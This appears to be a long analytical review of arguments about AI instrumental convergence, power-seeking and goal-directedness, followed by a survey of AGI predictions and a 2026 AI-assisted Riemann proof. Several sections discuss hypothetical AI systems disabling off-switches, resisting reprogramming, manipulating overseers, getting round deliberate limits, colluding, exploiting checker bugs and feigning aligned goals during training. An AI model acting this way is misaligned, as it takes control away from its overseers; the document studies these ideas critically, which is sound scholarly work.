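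A better reply looks at what many plans have in common. Suppose Sia has ten equally predictable plans, and nine of them start with earning money. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, but she will start by earning money about 90% of the time. In an online discussion of his draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow agreed that an early step is more likely to be chosen when many plans share it. But he said that such plans also tend to be less predictable, which counts against them, and that he didn't know which effect would be larger.

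Gallow also makes the very strange assumption that how much Sia likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other. She might love a world with 1,000 paperclips and hate one with 1,001. An agent that wants paperclips in the ordinary sense likes all the worlds that contain many of them, and money would help it reach those worlds. Gallow said that critics should object to his distribution of desires if they object to anything, and asked which distribution they would use instead. The question is fair, because any answer assumes something about the goals of future machines, and Bostrom's thesis was supposed to hold without such knowledge.

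In the preprint *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to avoid the problem by not using random goals. He considers an agent that is certain of its goal and needs time to achieve it. Like Russell's coffee robot, such an agent benefits from making people less likely to override it, whatever its goal is.

Clark adds that a goal of promoting human welfare would stop the agent from killing people but might not stop it from manipulating them. If 100 people out of 8 billion control the override, manipulating those 100 hardly changes humanity's total welfare. He concedes that his argument establishes an incentive without showing how large it is, so it doesn't predict what the agent will do.

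### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Gallow considers desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require even desire preservation. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent does not violate means-rationality by abandoning a goal, because it pursues the goal while it has it and afterwards no longer has that goal to pursue.

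In a familiar thought experiment, someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Most people expect him to refuse, because he can see that taking it would lead to murders, which he opposes. Suppose he takes it on Monday and kills someone on Tuesday. He kills nobody while he still opposes murder, and by the time he kills, he no longer has the goal of avoiding it. According to the timing argument, he hasn't made a mistake about means on either day. He might have had a moral reason to refuse the pill, or have been happier without it, but Bostrom's thesis can't depend on such reasons, because it is meant to cover machines that have no morality and no well-being.

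The natural reply is that Gandhi makes his mistake on Monday, when he swallows the pill. A critic in a LessWrong discussion of the paper makes this point with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants a blue wall and knows that she won't get one. Southan, Ward and Semler had anticipated this reply. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of means you will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because Marian no longer has the goal of painting the wall by the time she fails to paint it.

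Whether this exception is reasonable depends on what a goal is. Some goals are like plans. If a woman intends to run a marathon and then loses interest, it isn't irrational for her to stop training. Other goals are concerns about how the world turns out. A father who wants his children to be safe would not take a pill that made him indifferent to them, even if he knew he would feel no regret afterwards.

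The difference can be written as two ways of scoring the future. An agent could judge every future state by its present scale, V₀, and maximise

V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + … + V₀(sₙ),

or it could judge each state by the scale it will have at the time, and maximise

V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + … + Vₙ(sₙ).

Suppose a machine makes ten paperclips a day for ten days, but can change its goal after the first day and bake ten cakes a day instead. Keeping its goal is worth 100 by the first formula, and changing it is worth 10. Both are worth 100 by the second formula, and the machine would prefer to change if it could make cakes faster than paperclips.

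In the LessWrong discussion, Southan denied that the argument assumes the second formula. Southan claimed only that abandoning a goal is not instrumentally irrational, and accepted that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. Southan also found it plausible that developers will build machines whose preferences lead them to preserve their goals.

These concessions leave the argument with little bearing on behaviour. A machine that scores the future by the first formula will resist reprogramming, even if philosophers agree that it could rationally accept the change. The timing argument would matter more if developers found a way to build useful machines whose goals were like plans, since people could then correct them without resistance.

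### Two meanings of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the case for catastrophe uses the word "intelligence" in two ways. One premise is that machines will become more intelligent than people and escape human control. They say this premise requires general intelligence, the whole range of abilities that make people capable. Another premise is the orthogonality thesis, which they say requires only instrumental intelligence, or skill in finding means to a given end.

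People can ask whether their goals are worth having. A chemist who has spent ten years developing a nerve gas might decide that she ought to stop. If a superintelligent machine has general intelligence, it should be able to question its goals too, so we can't assume that it would go on making paperclips forever. If it has only instrumental intelligence, it might never question the paperclips, but then we need some other reason to think that it could outwit humanity. Müller and Cannon conclude that, either way, the two premises do not combine into a sound argument. They accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

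Bostrom's defenders can use the instrumental sense of "intelligence" throughout. *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which set out both of Bostrom's theses, takes intelligence to be roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning. Such reasoning can be very broad. A machine that was better than people at finding means to almost any end would be better at science, strategy and persuasion, which is all that Carlsmith's argument requires.

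Müller and Cannon could answer that nobody can be so good at strategy without understanding why people value what they do, and that a machine with this understanding would start to question its own goals. The first part is plausible, but an anthropologist can understand exactly why a village regards a hill as sacred and still feel no reluctance to walk on it. To question a goal, an agent also needs some standard to judge it by. The chemist already cared about other people when she reconsidered her work, whereas a machine that cared only about paperclips could reflect indefinitely and find no fault with making them. If reason alone can show that some goals are wrong, as some moral philosophers think, the machine might discover this, but it would still have to care about the discovery to change its goals.

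### What it means to promote a goal

The usual argument for instrumental convergence is that survival and resources promote almost any goal. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), Sharadin argues that this needs an account of what promoting a goal is, and that neither of the two kinds he considers supports a dangerous form of convergence. On a probabilistic account, an action promotes a goal by making the agent more likely to achieve it. On a fit-based account, promotion depends on how well the action fits the goal.

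On the probabilistic account, whether an action promotes a goal depends on what the action is compared with. Suppose a robot has a 90% chance of delivering coffee if it ignores its off-switch, 95% if it disables the switch, and 99% if it asks its owner to leave the switch alone. Disabling the switch promotes the goal compared with doing nothing, but not compared with asking. If any improvement on doing nothing counts, we can't predict much about what agents will do from the fact that an action promotes their goals. Every agent would have some reason to press a button that raised its chance of success by one in a trillion, but we wouldn't expect agents to go out of their way to press it. If only the best option counts, we can't say that disabling off-switches promotes most goals without knowing what else the agents could do.

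A defender of instrumental convergence can avoid the word "promote" by comparing the expected values of all of an agent's options, as Gallow does. This removes the puzzle about what to compare an action with. But the defender can then no longer infer Goal Pursuit directly from Goal Realization, since what an agent will do depends on each option's drawbacks and on the alternatives.

Whether a means is rational for an agent also depends on the agent's other goals, as in Thorstad's bank robber example. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) applies this point to off-switches, since disabling an off-switch can serve one of an agent's goals and defeat another.

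### Agents that are unsure of their objectives

Peter Eckersley thought that machines would converge on disempowering others because they were given a complete and certain ranking of outcomes. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) conjectured that agents uncertain about their objectives would not do so. He also wanted such agents because some sets of ethical judgements don't fit into any complete ranking.

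One of his examples concerns populations of different sizes. Imagine a million people who each have a welfare of 100. It seems no worse if they rise to 101 and a billion more people exist with a welfare of 1, at which life is just worth living. A population of the same total size in which everybody has 2 seems at least as good as that, and it would be better still if everybody had 3. But most people think that a billion lives at 3 are no better than the original million at 100. The first three judgements imply that they are better, so no ranking can fit all four.

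Eckersley proposes letting the machine be uncertain about some of the comparisons. He proves that it must be uncertain about at least two, because if only one were uncertain, the other three together would determine it. The machine could treat some outcomes as impossible to compare, or assign probabilities, such as a 70% chance that one outcome is better than another.

An agent that is uncertain about its goals can be just as interested in power as one that is certain. Suppose a machine thinks there is a 70% chance that it should make paperclips and a 30% chance that it should make staples. Steel is useful for both, so being uncertain gives the machine no reason to leave other people's steel alone. It might even want more general-purpose resources than a machine that was certain, because it has to prepare for two possible goals.

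Russell's uncertain robot kept its off-switch working because its owner knew something about what was good for her that the robot didn't. Clark's argument covers only agents that are certain of their goals. Clark accepts that uncertain agents would prefer to defer to people, provided they judge their own uncertainty accurately and people use the override sensibly. Eckersley's conjecture is therefore plausible for machines that are unsure what people want and expect to learn it from them. A machine that could settle its doubts without human help would have less reason to defer.

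A different problem arises when the machine can't compare outcomes, because it still has to do something. Eckersley lists several options, including doing nothing, asking a person and choosing at random, and says none is ideal. A machine that asks a person is much safer than one that chooses at random, even though their preferences have the same gaps.

### Tarsney's partial defence

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* defends part of the thesis that Gallow attacks. Tarsney defines an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over final outcomes that it can bring about. Like Gallow, he considers agents with random goals, but he assumes less about those goals. He assumes that swapping the values of any outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals, that no set of goals is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything.

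Tarsney proves that if one position lets an agent do everything it could do from another, and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first position than the second. If the extra abilities let the agent make any outcome a little more likely at the expense of any other, it is almost certain to choose the first position and would take at least a small risk to get there. Survival usually extends an agent's abilities in this way, because a destroyed agent can't affect anything and a surviving one could get roughly the same result by doing nothing.

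Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about survival mainly because they describe outcomes differently. Tarsney's agent cares about final outcomes, and it can reach the same outcome by more than one route. Gallow's agent might care about the route as part of the outcome, so no position ever offers all the outcomes that another does. People care about routes too. Most would rather earn money than steal it. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be attracted to seeking power as averse to it, so these preferences may cancel out. That is reasonable for an agent chosen at random, but developers can try to train a real one to be averse to seeking power.

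Tarsney's own doubts come from choices where each option gives the agent a different kind of power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25% and leaves each of the rest at about 8%. An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster prefers the first option, which gives it a 100% chance of a good result instead of about 92%. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of about 11%. Tarsney uses a choice like this to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and predict from the ranking what an agent with unknown goals will prefer.

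Absolute power avoids this difficulty, but how tempting it is depends on what the agent already has. Suppose a successful takeover gives the agent its best outcome, worth 1, and a failed attempt gives it its worst, worth 0. An agent whose present situation is worth 0.95 will try only if its chance of success is above 95%, while one whose situation is worth 0.05 will try if the chance is above 5%. The agents to worry about are therefore those that are hard to please and have a realistic chance of winning. Tarsney thinks we may learn rather little from instrumental convergence in a world like the present one, where nobody comes close to absolute power and seeking it has serious downsides.

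One agent's power, in his sense, also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with whatever another suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who defend the claim that AI systems will seek power and self-preservation, therefore also need their separate claim that these systems will form goals that conflict with human ones.

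## The view that AI systems will not be single-minded maximisers

Gallow's Sia and Russell's coffee robot each give every possible outcome a value on one fixed scale and always pick the option with the highest expected value. Decision theorists call such an agent an expected-utility maximiser.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) explains why a powerful maximiser would be dangerous. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube are rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects, even though everything could be a red cube. A maximiser with almost any large-scale goal has a similar reason to want control of whatever could affect the result.

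Katja Grace and several other critics accept this, but doubt that developers are building maximisers. Their opponents reply that capable systems will come to resemble maximisers even if nobody intends it, because any other way of choosing is wasteful.

### The money pump

Suppose a robot prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa, and cocoa to tea. It has a cup of tea, and a trader offers to swap the tea for cocoa for 10 cents. The robot prefers cocoa, so it pays. The trader then offers coffee for the cocoa, and finally tea for the coffee, each for another 10 cents. The robot accepts both offers and ends up with its tea back and 30 cents poorer. The trader can then repeat the cycle, which philosophers call a money pump.

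The argument from money pumps to maximisers uses a theorem about four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. The robot violates this condition.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery ticket that might win A to an otherwise identical ticket that might win B.
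- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, but not when the chance is too low.

An agent that meets all four conditions acts as if it were choosing the option with the highest value of

p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ,

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the option's possible outcomes and u₁ to uₙ are their values to the agent. If violating any of the conditions lets other people drain an agent's resources, developers and competition should remove the violations. Advanced AI systems would then behave like maximisers.

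### Bales's objections

In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects each step of this argument. Nobody has found a money pump for agents that violate continuity. For example, a medical robot might refuse to accept any risk of killing a patient in order to save money. It would pay a dollar to remove even a one-in-a-trillion risk. This may be foolish, but the robot gets a little safety for each dollar, so nobody can trap it in a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off.

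Adam Bales also doubts that competition will remove every preference that a trader could exploit. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each director is consistent. Suppose three directors rank three factory sites as XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Companies with boards like this survive in competitive markets.

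A money pump endangers a robot with circular preferences only if somebody knows about those preferences, wants to exploit them, and can offer the right trades. Even a robot with perfectly consistent preferences can lose its money to a swindler who understands the stock market better than it does. Developers might therefore do better to teach the robot about finance than to make all its preferences consistent, which would also take an enormous amount of computation.

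A machine that redesigns itself might have reasons to keep its inconsistent preferences. The simplest way to make the drinks robot consistent is to reverse its preference for cocoa over tea. The new version would pay to swap cocoa for tea, even though the present robot prefers cocoa. Grace adds that a machine that changes one comparison to correct a circle of preferences could end up with a different circle.

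Even if we knew that an AI system would be a maximiser, we could not predict what it would do from that alone. The drinks robot's trades make sense if it likes cocoa best at noon, coffee best at one o'clock and tea best at two. Any behaviour maximises some scale of value, such as one that gives 1 to exactly that behaviour and 0 to everything else. To predict that a system will seek power, we have to add an assumption about what it values, and the prediction then depends mostly on that assumption.

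These objections refute the claim that advanced AI must be a maximiser. But Bales accepts that competition will probably push AI systems somewhat towards being maximisers, especially where people could exploit them.

Instrumental convergence also requires much less than perfect consistency. Suppose the drinks robot would rather serve any of its three drinks than serve nothing, and someone is about to switch it off. It will serve a drink if it disables the switch and nothing otherwise. It therefore has the same reason as Russell's robot to disable the switch, even though its preferences are inconsistent enough for a trader to take all its money.

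### Degrees of goal-directedness

Perfect maximisation requires too much computation for any physical system, so Grace calls anything that pushes towards a goal, including a person, a "pseudo-agent" at best. On her spectrum of pseudo-agents, an ordinary thermostat is near one end, and a thermostat that also opens and closes windows is a little further along. A system near the other end keeps a room at 68 degrees by rebuilding the house, paying for research and founding a mining empire.

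She thinks that systems near the thermostat's end could do much useful work. A household robot might follow a huge number of rules, such as "if you are in the hallway, move north", that together keep a house tidy. It would not tend to look for new ways of tidying or to make itself more consistent.

Buyers may also prefer systems of this kind. Grace observes that employers often want people who follow the rules rather than people who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. She imagines an AI system that makes Walmart more profitable by forecasting sales and planning strategy, as a good manager would, and never considers manipulating people's brains with nanotechnology. Many systems might also have only short-term goals. For example, a chess player who cares only about her current timed game should not spend that time raising money for better training.

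However, a system that can't find new ways to reach its goal is often not very useful. A tidying robot that follows fixed rules may get stuck when a guest leaves a suitcase in the hall. Customers who want to leave a job to a machine will pay for one that can get past the suitcase, and the same ability could help it get past a person who is trying to stop it. Grace recognises that goal-directed systems have a commercial advantage, and she expects people to build more of them than is good for society because some of the harm will fall on others.

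She also says that people are not very far along the spectrum but are "enough like utility-maximizers already to be alarming". So her argument does not rule out danger from systems in the middle. It does show that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must say how goal-directed a system has to be to cause one and how strongly markets and training push systems towards that point, and nobody has measured either.

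### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expects AI to become superhuman at almost everything, but not necessarily as an agent. He proposes that general intelligence could consist of many services, each doing a limited task. One service would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything a single general agent could.

Eric Drexler argues that Bostrom's orthogonality thesis limits how widely instrumental convergence applies. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a superintelligent system can have a goal that ends in a few seconds. Google's translation system has no aim beyond translating the sentence it has been given. A more intelligent version would translate better, but would still gain nothing by surviving afterwards or acquiring more computers.

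He applies the same idea to an example from the AI researcher Nate Soares, in which a superintelligent system trying to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for its experiments. Medical research already consists of many separate jobs, such as modelling cells, designing experiments, reviewing proposals and allocating money. Different AI systems could do these jobs while people approved the experiments and the treatments. No system would need "cure cancer" as its goal, so none would have a reason to kidnap anyone.

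Some tasks are less limited than they sound. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that a machine trying to play the best possible game of chess could benefit from turning all available resources into chess-playing machinery. A limit on time and cost would remove this incentive, and Drexler points out that practical tasks usually have such limits.

The services might still collude. Drexler thinks developers can prevent this by using many systems that have different training and information, keep no memory of earlier tasks, and check each other's proposals. If ten independent reviewers each have a 50% chance of noticing a dangerous plan, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But that chance could be as high as 50% if the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spot.

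The weakest part of the proposal is Drexler's claim that general agents offer "no compelling value". Somebody has to tell a service what to do at every stage, while an agent can make those decisions itself. Drexler admits that people may build agents with open-ended goals such as making money. He describes a system with internet access that bets on a fall in share prices and then crashes a power grid to cause one.

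Grace defends a more modest version of his claim. A person who can multiply in her head has an advantage over someone with a calculator when buying groceries, but very little when buying a house, because the time spent on the calculator hardly matters there. Similarly, people with good AI tools might do nearly as well as autonomous agents on large projects such as scientific research. They would do worse where speed is essential, such as when defending a computer network during an attack.

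She also doubts that an agent somewhat more intelligent than a person would gain much power by itself. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with John von Neumann working on it. People are powerful mainly because they share knowledge and cooperate. But Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at both.

By 2026, AI companies were selling agents that could work on a programming task for hours, choosing their own steps and using other software. This is strong evidence against Drexler's expectation that people would have little reason to want such agents. In 2023 he conceded that LLMs seemed to make general agents easier to build than he had thought. A single LLM can also write, translate and program, whereas he had imagined separate systems for such tasks.

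Other parts of his account have proved more accurate. The same model that runs an agent can also translate one sentence and stop, so broad ability does not require a lasting goal. Most agents work on finite tasks. But customers do want systems that pursue goals without supervision, so people can no longer rely on a lack of demand to keep such systems rare.

### Goals in plain words

Many of these systems are language agents, programs that repeatedly call an LLM to make plans, choose actions and record the results. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023) that this design makes it much easier to give AI the right goals.

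A language agent's owner can state its goal in ordinary words instead of as a reward. If she tells the agent to win a boat race, the LLM already interprets "win" in a way that excludes circling for points. The agent also doesn't have to learn its goal from rewards, as the CoinRun agent did. The agent stores its goals, plans and memories as text, so people can read them.

This is an improvement on agents trained from scratch to maximise a score. But the written goal is only an input to the LLM, and the LLM's training determines how it responds. If training has taught the model to make its work look successful whether or not it is, people won't discover this by reading "write a reliable program" in its memory.

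An agent that understands its goal perfectly can still have a reason to remove obstacles to it. Elliot Olds's stock-trading machine would have a reason to keep running however clearly its owner wrote the instruction. Language agents therefore reduce the danger of misunderstood orders more than that of instrumental convergence. Goldstein himself has since joined Cappelen and Hawthorne in defending the claim that AI systems will seek power.

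### Reward and goals

Alexander Turner's doubts about his own theorems rest on the difference between a reward and a goal, which he explained in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, a reward optimizer would skip the pizza if it could get the reward anyway. Turner argues that training with rewards doesn't usually produce such agents.

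In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each action a in a situation s changes the network's weights by

α × R × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to the action, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that raises that probability fastest. R is the reward, and α is a small number that scales the change. The reward therefore controls how strongly training reinforces the action, but the network doesn't need to represent what a reward is.

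Developers might train a cleaning robot by pressing a button in another room to reward it. If the robot never presses the button itself during training, that action is never reinforced. The robot could become excellent at cleaning without developing any tendency to seek out the button.

Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay is about methods of this kind, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly and don't plan with a model of the world. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the forum LessWrong, reports an objection by the pseudonymous writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The objection is convincing for systems that choose actions by predicting how much reward each will bring. LeCun's proposed planner would be similar, since it searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost.

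Agents that don't care about reward can still learn to be persistent. Suppose a programming task has ten obstacles, and the agent gets a reward only if it finishes. An agent that gets past each obstacle 80% of the time will finish about 11% of its tasks, while one that succeeds 99% of the time will finish about 90%. Training on such tasks reinforces whatever gets the agent past obstacles. Some obstacles are faults in the code, but others may be limits people set on purpose, such as a password the agent isn't supposed to have. Training will also reinforce getting round these limits unless developers penalise it.

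Rewards can also lead an AI to value a means as an end. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often combine what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. For example, a shop owner might reward an AI manager for keeping plenty of cash, because cash is useful in emergencies. The manager could learn to value cash for its own sake and hoard it even when the shop needs a new roof. It would then seek resources without first working out that they are useful.

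### Counting possible goals

In *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope disputed another argument for expecting AI systems to have bad goals. According to this argument, a capable system with almost any long-term goal might behave well during training so that it could pursue the goal later. Since only a few of the possible goals are the ones its developers intended, training can seem likely to produce a system that only pretends to share their aims.

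Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. Suppose a network has been trained on labelled photographs to detect cats, and we show it 20 new pictures. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible patterns of yes-or-no answers, and only one is entirely correct. If each were equally likely, a perfect score would happen about one time in a million, but good networks often achieve it. Training strongly favours some patterns over others, so counting the possible patterns is a poor guide to which one a network will learn. Belrose and Pope also reject the idea that a network is a planning machine with an empty slot into which training puts a goal.

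Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every goal that fits the training is equally likely has the same weakness. Grace offers a related reason for optimism. People who fear that AI will learn values that are almost right often imagine it leaving out something essential, such as a dislike of boredom. She compares this to drawing a face without a nose, a mistake that a child might make when drawing from memory but that a network trained on photographs hardly ever makes.

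Belrose and Pope show that counting goals is not in itself evidence of danger, but this isn't evidence that training will produce good goals. Their opponents can argue that training favours simple goals, and that some simple goals are bad. Grace herself makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the goals its developers want, since its real goals could be almost anything. Developers can see when a network draws a face badly, but a system that was pretending would pass their tests.

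## What AI performance shows about the doubts on general intelligence

Sceptics about AGI have made testable predictions. A failed prediction counts against the reasoning behind it, though the doubt itself may still be correct.

| Date | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Doubt it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Landgrebe and Smith: no machine can master human dialogue in full | Judges usually took an LLM for the human in five-minute chats | AGI is impossible |
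| January 2022 | LeCun: no model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", will learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Wrong by 2023 | Present methods will fail |
| 2022 | Marcus: AI will not manage three of five listed tasks by 2029 | Open | Present methods will fail; AGI is distant |
| June 2024 | Chollet: scaling up LLMs will not solve his ARC puzzles | Six months later a version of o3 matched human scores, using a new method as well as scale | Present methods will fail |
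| End of 2024 | Marcus: AI will do fewer than eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Open | Present methods will fail; AGI is distant |
| October 2026 | The mathematician Terence Tao: current AI cannot touch the Riemann hypothesis, and more progress may come around 2050 | A proof appeared five weeks later | AGI is distant (indirectly) |
| October 2026 | Landgrebe and Smith: models will fail tests whose material keeps changing | No deadline | AGI is impossible |

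A list like this favours the optimists, because a prediction that a feat is decades away can be proved wrong at any time but can't be proved right for decades. Optimists have made bad predictions too. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because machines would do better within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the following year.

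Gary Marcus fixed the terms of his bets in advance, which makes them more useful than most predictions. Musk never accepted the first bet, which was for $100,000. Miles Brundage, who had worked on policy at OpenAI, accepted the second. It lists ten tasks for AI, including mastering almost any new video game within hours and turning arbitrary published proofs into code that a computer can check. Three of the ten require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel prize, with little or no human help. Brundage wins only if AI can do eight of the tasks, which must include at least one of those three.

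### Conversation

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued that a machine must be able to hold a conversation to count as AGI, and that no machine ever would. Their reasons were that no known kind of mathematical model fits dialogue, that conversations vary too much for any amount of data to be enough, and that people leave much of what they mean unsaid. They expected machines to converse only in highly restricted settings.

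In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had each judge exchange text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knew internet culture, judges picked it over the real human 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36% of the time. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, fooled the judges 23% of the time, so the five-minute test was not very demanding.

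Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2019 that Turing's test, as he described it, is not a useful criterion for AGI, so they did not change their standard after the result. Their own standard was a conversation on an open-ended variety of topics in which the person makes no special effort to accommodate the machine. Chatbots now meet the first part of this standard, since people discuss their taxes, divorces and homework with the same program. Whether they meet the second part is less clear, because users still have to watch for invented facts and may have to repeat what they said last month.

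### Puzzles, mathematics problems and long tasks

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs François Chollet's puzzles, has released two harder versions as models have improved. The best verified scores on the original set had reached about 98% by 2026. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of games without instructions, all of which people can solve. The best model at the time scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored about 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

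ARC Prize also tested Astra with software features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of the game, and it scored 99.9%. The lower score, from ARC Prize's standard software, is the fair one to compare with other models. Optimists about present methods can say that an LLM with a better memory system solved the games, while critics can say that the LLM needed something extra to do so.

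FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of very hard mathematics problems. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the one problem that no AI had yet solved. The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch published a corrected set in between, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the early failures may therefore have been mistakes in the answer key.

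The research group METR estimates the length of task at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. It defines a task's length as the time skilled people take to complete it. The estimate was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, about 3.5 hours for GPT-5, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

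An agent with a 16-hour horizon can't replace someone for two working days, because it fails half the time on tasks of that length. If failures came at a constant rate, it would complete about 96% of one-hour tasks but only 18% of 40-hour tasks. Yann LeCun was therefore right that success falls as answers get longer. But the length at which it falls to half has grown more than 250-fold since GPT-4, so the decline comes much later than his argument suggested.

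### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at numbers whose real part is exactly ½. If this is true, there are tight limits on how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026, Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had made progress on a related problem. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof.

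He published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called a kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. A week earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, had explained why that check isn't enough by itself. For example, code that defined the zeta function slightly wrongly could contain a valid proof of something else.

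The people who maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, applied the blog's four tests within a day and reported the results in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026). Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent kernels accepted the proof. The communities declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

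Claude also had a part in the checking. Andrew Sutherland of MIT used Anthropic's programming agent to run the checks he describes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). Claude wrote one of the kernels, con-leche, under heavy human supervision, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026). This circularity is worrying because discoveries of kernel bugs spiked in 2026, and an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner (2026) wrote in *Riemann con leche* that he had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Sutherland found that two other kernels, nanoda and lean4lean, also accepted the proof, and all the kernels are unlikely to share the same bug.

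It is therefore reasonable to believe that the theorem is true and that the code proves it. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic cut the code to about 76,000 lines, and that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the shortened version with several tools and found no errors. Human understanding of the proof lags behind this checking. Rubinstein's own explanation ran to 265 pages and was still incomplete. The figure of 250,000 pages that many newspapers printed was a joke by Alpöge.

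Other mathematicians produced written versions of more than 1,000 pages with a lot of help from AI. At the start of December nobody had completed an independent human review of these, but nobody had found a fundamental error either (Root.cz, *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*). On 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published a six-page account of the central argument (MeteoWeb, *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani*, 2026). The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize (International Business Times Australia, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

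### What the mathematics counts against

The proof counts against confident claims that a difficult achievement is far away. Tao is among the most accomplished living mathematicians and had worked with AI himself. His remarks about 2050 come second-hand from LeCun's former co-author Tony Zador, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said he had not expected to see even a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, proved in his lifetime. OpenAI announced a proof of the weaker result in October.

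It also counts against the idea that models only repeat their training data. The model could not have memorised the answer, as it might with an exam question, because nobody had one. Six weeks before the announcement, Landgrebe and Smith had written that machines would fail on token sequences that were not in their training data. They can reply that mathematics is what they call a logic system, one that explicit equations can capture, and that their argument concerns complex systems such as people. That reply protects their main thesis, but they made no exception for mathematics in their claim about token sequences.

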